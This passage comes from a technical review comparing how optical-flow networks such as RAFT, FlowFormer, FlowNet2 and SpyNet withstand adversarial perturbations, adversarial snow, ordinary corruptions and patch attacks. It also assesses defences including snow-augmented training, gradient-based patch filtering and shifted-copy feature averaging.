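| Adversarial snow | 16.83 | 16.28 | 9.94 | 10.32 | 9.85 | 7.10 |

I-FGSM did less damage than PCFA to every network, so a test with I-FGSM alone would make all six look more stable than they are. I-FGSM reached 99% of PCFA's shift on Robust FlowNetC but only about 65% on FlowNet2 and SpyNet, the two most stable networks, so it exaggerates their lead. Still, for faint changes to individual pixels, a sign attack gives nearly the same ranking as a stronger optimiser. The only differences are that RAFT swaps places with GMA, and Robust FlowNetC with FlowFormer.

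### Adversarial snow

The snow attack gives a different ranking. It scatters 3,000 snowflakes through the three-dimensional scene, using Sintel's depth maps and camera positions. In the second frame, each flake appears where its fall and the camera's movement would put it, and nearer objects hide it. A flake that is either hidden or visible would give the attack no gradient, so the renderer uses a smooth visibility instead:

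V = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − D)))

Here d is the distance from the camera to the flake, and D is the distance to the scene at that pixel. With β = 30, the setting for computing gradients, a flake 0.1 units in front of a wall has a visibility of 0.95, and a flake 0.1 units behind it has 0.05. For the finished images, β is 250, which makes the edge almost sharp.

The attack then uses Adam instead of sign steps to adjust the position, motion, colour and transparency of every flake, bringing the predicted flow closer to zero. A penalty on the squared displacement, divided by the flake's distance, keeps the flakes close to their random starting points. The attack has no L2 or L∞ budget because snow drastically changes the pixels it covers. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that people cannot tell the optimised snow from random snow.

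Under this attack, FlowFormer moves from last place to first and FlowNet2 from second place to last. *Distracting Downpour* describes a general reversal, in which the networks that best resisted small per-pixel changes suffer most, but the pattern is clear only for FlowFormer and FlowNet2. SpyNet loses first place but ends up level with RAFT and GMA, and Robust FlowNetC does badly under every attack in the table.

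Much of the reversal already appears with random snow, which moves FlowNet2's flow by 11.95 pixels and FlowFormer's by 3.27. Optimising the flakes adds 3 to 6 pixels to the shift on every network, with no obvious link to accuracy. This more than doubles the shift on RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer but increases it by only 41% to 58% on the other three. The accurate networks are therefore less affected by snow, but they are not especially resistant to an attacker who controls it.

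The likely reason is that some networks resolve motion more finely than others. In the published flow fields, RAFT and FlowFormer show small circles where they detected single flakes, while FlowNet2, SpyNet and Robust FlowNetC spread the flakes' motion over the background. The accurate networks' predictions change least, even though damage is measured as distance from the initial flow, so that correctly estimating a flake's motion adds to it.

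On a subset of 115 frame pairs, optimised rain and sparks did about as much damage as snow, but optimised fog never changed any network's flow by more than 3.4 pixels. RAFT and GMA reacted most to changes in the particles' motion, while FlowFormer, SpyNet and Robust FlowNetC reacted most to changes in colour and transparency.

### Ordinary image corruptions

A third way to rank networks is by how well they withstand ordinary noise, blur and bad weather. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) applied 20 such corruptions to the 2,000 test frames of Spring, a high-resolution rendered benchmark. They tuned the corruptions to similar strength using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. They aimed for about 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, to which the score is more sensitive.

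They then measured how far each network's flow moved from its prediction on the clean frames. None of the networks had trained on Spring. Averaging their results by type of corruption gives, in pixels:

| Network | Error on clean frames | All 20 corruptions | Four kinds of noise | Rain and snow | All except rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 1.89 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 2.63 |
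| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 2.65 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 3.13 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 2.35 |
| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.2 | 15.1 | 3.09 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 6.8 | 24.8 | 3.52 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.5 | 51.8 | 2.04 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.9 | 40.0 | 3.61 |

SEA-RAFT and MS-RAFT+ are later versions of RAFT, and GMFlow is a transformer.

Across all 20 corruptions, accurate networks tend to be somewhat more stable, but Oei and colleagues call the trend weak and nonlinear. It also depends heavily on rain and snow, which account for 74% of FlowNet2's total. Without them, FlowNet2 rises from eighth place to second. Both corruptions extend the particle renderer from *Distracting Downpour*, so they are not fully independent evidence that accurate networks handle weather better.

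The noise results look more like PCFA's ranking. RAFT's and FlowFormer's predictions change most, while FlowNet2 and SpyNet are among the three most stable networks. Oei and colleagues attribute both patterns to accurate networks' reliance on fine detail, which noise and adversarial perturbations disturb. SEA-RAFT is an exception, with the lowest error on clean frames and almost the lowest sensitivity to noise. An accurate network therefore need not be sensitive to noise, although *RobustSpring* does not test SEA-RAFT against adversarial attacks.

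Even on the same corrupted frames, the ranking depends on the measure. GMFlow is second by average shift but last by the share of pixels whose flow moves more than 1 pixel, at 40.89%. By that share FlowNet2 is second, at 18.84%. FlowNet2 therefore makes fewer but much larger errors. The median over the 20 corruptions, which limits the influence of rain and snow, is lowest for SEA-RAFT at 1.20, followed by GMA at 1.39. (The text of *RobustSpring* names GMA as the lowest, in conflict with its own table.)

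Oei and colleagues point out that a network with the same output for every input would be perfectly robust by this measure but useless, so they publish robustness alongside accuracy.

### Larger benchmarks and the networks of 2026

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 57 checkpoints, three datasets, nine attacks and 23 corruptions. Its main finding is that networks with leading benchmark results consistently lacked reliability and did not generalise well. It also reports correlations between accuracy, reliability and generalisation when networks are grouped by features such as design and number of parameters. The main finding fits the PCFA ranking, but it does not mean that less accurate networks are safer. Under adversarial snow, FlowFormer's flow moves by 7 pixels, which is already unreliable, but the flow of the less accurate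 FlowNet2 moves by 17.

One architecture can have several checkpoints, or sets of trained weights. Bauer (2025) notes in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* that results are not comparable between networks with different fine-tuning. RAFT's error on clean KITTI training frames, for example, was 5.86 pixels in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, which used weights not fine-tuned on KITTI, but 0.63 pixels in Scheurer and colleagues' patch experiments. A ranking of architectures based on such different checkpoints would partly reflect differences in training data.

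None of these comparisons covers the 2026 transformers, such as FreeFlow, FlowIt and FAST, or Chanda and Kumar's foundation-model network. *FlowBench* predates them, and You and colleagues aimed their 2026 infrared attack at RAFT and PWC-Net. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions* (2024) describes an earlier network that also borrows features from a large pretrained model. This network, SAMFlow, uses features from the segmentation model SAM and is more accurate than FlowFormer, but the benchmark covers corruptions, not attacks.

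The robustness of older transformers is a poor guide to that of the new ones. FlowFormer was the least stable of six networks under PCFA and the most stable under snow, but it still has the cost volume that FreeFlow removed. Whether removing it helps against gradient attacks is an open question. Running PCFA or a long PGD attack on FreeFlow's published benchmarks would do much to answer it.

### Training on altered frames

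Schrodi and colleagues tried adversarial training, the standard but slow defence for classifiers, on flow networks and used MI-FGSM as an additional test. This tests whether the network has learned to resist only one particular sequence of sign steps, but it is a poor check for gradient masking because MI-FGSM relies on the same gradients as I-FGSM. A perturbation transferred from another network, or a search without gradients, would be a better check.

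Training with random noise takes less compute but gives little protection. FlowFormer was trained this way, and PCFA still changed its predicted flow more than any other network's in the comparison.

Random snow worked better, at least against snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT after adding unoptimised snow to none, half or all of the Sintel final frames in the last phase of training:

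| Frames with snow | Sintel clean (AEE) | Sintel final (AEE) | KITTI (F1-all) | Shift under random snow | Shift under adversarial snow | Shift under adversarial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.642 | 3.167 | 5.65% | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 |
| Half | 1.589 | 3.155 | 5.54% | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| All | 1.551 | 3.384 | 5.69% | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 |

Retraining RAFT with snow in half the frames reduced the effect of adversarial snow by 62% and slightly improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, although adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. Some of the protection carried over to rain and sparks but none to fog, where the shift rose from 0.87 to 0.93 pixels. The experiment covers only weather. Before retraining, RAFT handled snow fairly well but per-pixel perturbations badly, so there is no reason to expect this training to help against I-FGSM or PCFA.

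### Detecting and removing patches

Another approach is to clean the network's input without changing the network. Adversarial patches tend to have sharp edges and strong contrasts, so two defences detect large image gradients, which are large changes in colour between neighbouring pixels. Image gradients are different from the loss gradients that an attacker computes.

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), first developed for classifiers, divides the frame into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If the image gradients in a block add up to more than a threshold, LGS marks the whole block and darkens its pixels:

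new colour = old colour × (1 − min(1, 15G))

where G is the gradient at the pixel, scaled so that the strongest gradient in the frame is 1. A marked pixel with G = 0.02 keeps 70% of its brightness, and one with G above 0.067 turns black.

Inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP), designed for systems that recognise actions from optical flow, uses second derivatives. It checks the marked pixels again, then fills them in with colours from their surroundings.

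Both defences include operations without a useful derivative, such as thresholds. A patch optimised without accounting for the defences may therefore fail even if stronger patches exist. Scheurer and colleagues built attacks that account for them, substituting simple derivatives for the missing ones, as in the adaptive attacks on classifiers. They also added a loss term that penalises sharp edges in the patch, to help it stay below the detection threshold.

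The table shows how far a patch 100 pixels wide moved the flow outside the patch on KITTI. An "aware" patch is one optimised against the defence in question:

| Network | No defence | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, aware patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
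| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

On FlowNetC, both defences look excellent against an ordinary patch. When the patch is designed to counter the defence, ILP removes only a quarter of the damage and LGS about two thirds. LGS leaves a shift of 23 pixels, far larger than the shift in any of the other six networks without a defence. On those six, both defences make the flow less stable, even against patches not designed to counter them.

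This happens because the defences degrade frames without a patch. Trees, signs and road markings also have strong gradients, so the filter removes useful detail all over the image. LGS raised RAFT's error on clean frames from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels, and ILP raised it to 1.36. The most effective patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer contained fine, high-contrast noise. Since the filter works relative to the strongest gradients in the frame, such a patch can concentrate the filtering on itself and spare the rest of the image. RAFT's flow then improves in large areas, and this improvement counts as a shift from the unattacked prediction.

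Scheurer and colleagues tested this explanation with a hand-made checkerboard patch. The patch moved RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS and 1.53 with ILP, about as much as the optimised patches did.

The measure therefore overstates how much the patch harms a defended network, but the verdict on the defences still holds. Undefended RAFT has an error of 0.63 pixels on clean frames, and the patch moves its flow by 0.33 pixels, so its error under attack should stay below about 1 pixel. RAFT with either defence has a larger error than that even on clean frames.

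### Averaging over shifted copies

For perturbations of the whole frame, Lao and colleagues proposed a defence in October 2025 that requires no training. It makes many copies of the image, each shifted by up to d pixels horizontally and vertically, and runs the network's feature extractor on every copy. It then shifts the feature maps back into alignment and averages them:

averaged features = (1/N) · Σᵢ shift back(φ(shifted copy i)), with N = (2d + 1)²

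where φ is the feature extractor. With d = 3 there are 49 copies. In RAFT, only the feature extractor runs 49 times, while the more expensive matching runs once.

The defence assumes that a perturbation computed for one exact pixel grid has different effects on the shifted copies, so that averaging partly cancels them. If the N effects are equally large and uncorrelated, the average is 1/√N as large as a single effect. With an average correlation of ρ between them, the factor is

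√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

For 49 copies and ρ = 0, the factor is 0.14, so averaging would remove 86% of the effect. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of an image classifier, under an attack that took the shifts into account. Those correlations give factors between 0.33 and 0.65, so averaging would remove a third to two thirds of the effect.

Tests of the defence for optical flow used RAFT on DAVIS, a set of videos made for object segmentation. The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD on the first frame, with PGD steps of ε/4. The defence recovered up to 29.2% of the lost accuracy. For example, if an attack raised the error from 5 pixels to 15, a 29.2% recovery would lower it to about 12. Averaging the features worked better than averaging 49 separate flow fields. Against simulated weather, the defence recovered only 7.5% of the loss for snow and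 3.7% for rain.

On stereo matching, the best result for shifted copies was a much larger reduction in error, at 71.9%. Under PGD at ε = 0.005, they cut the average disparity error of the stereo network PSMNet from 63.97 to 17.98 pixels, but the simpler method of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, cut it to 11.06. At ε = 0.02, shifted copies were clearly better, with an error of 77.59 pixels compared with 149.00 for randomised smoothing, but 96% of the pixels were still wrong.

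Lao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on classifiers, which computes its gradient through every shifted copy. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 46.37% without the defence, 55.17% with it, and 52.39% with it when the attack was adaptive. The adaptive attack cancelled about a third of the gain. They report no such attack for optical flow, so the 29.2% applies only to an attacker who does not know about the defence.

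They argue that the memory requirement would deter an adaptive attacker, because attacking one image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 10.6 GB, up from 346 MB. But many graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker can avoid most of the increase by backpropagating through the copies one at a time and adding up the gradients. On RAFT, each PGD step would then need 49 backward passes through the feature extractor but only one through the matching stage.
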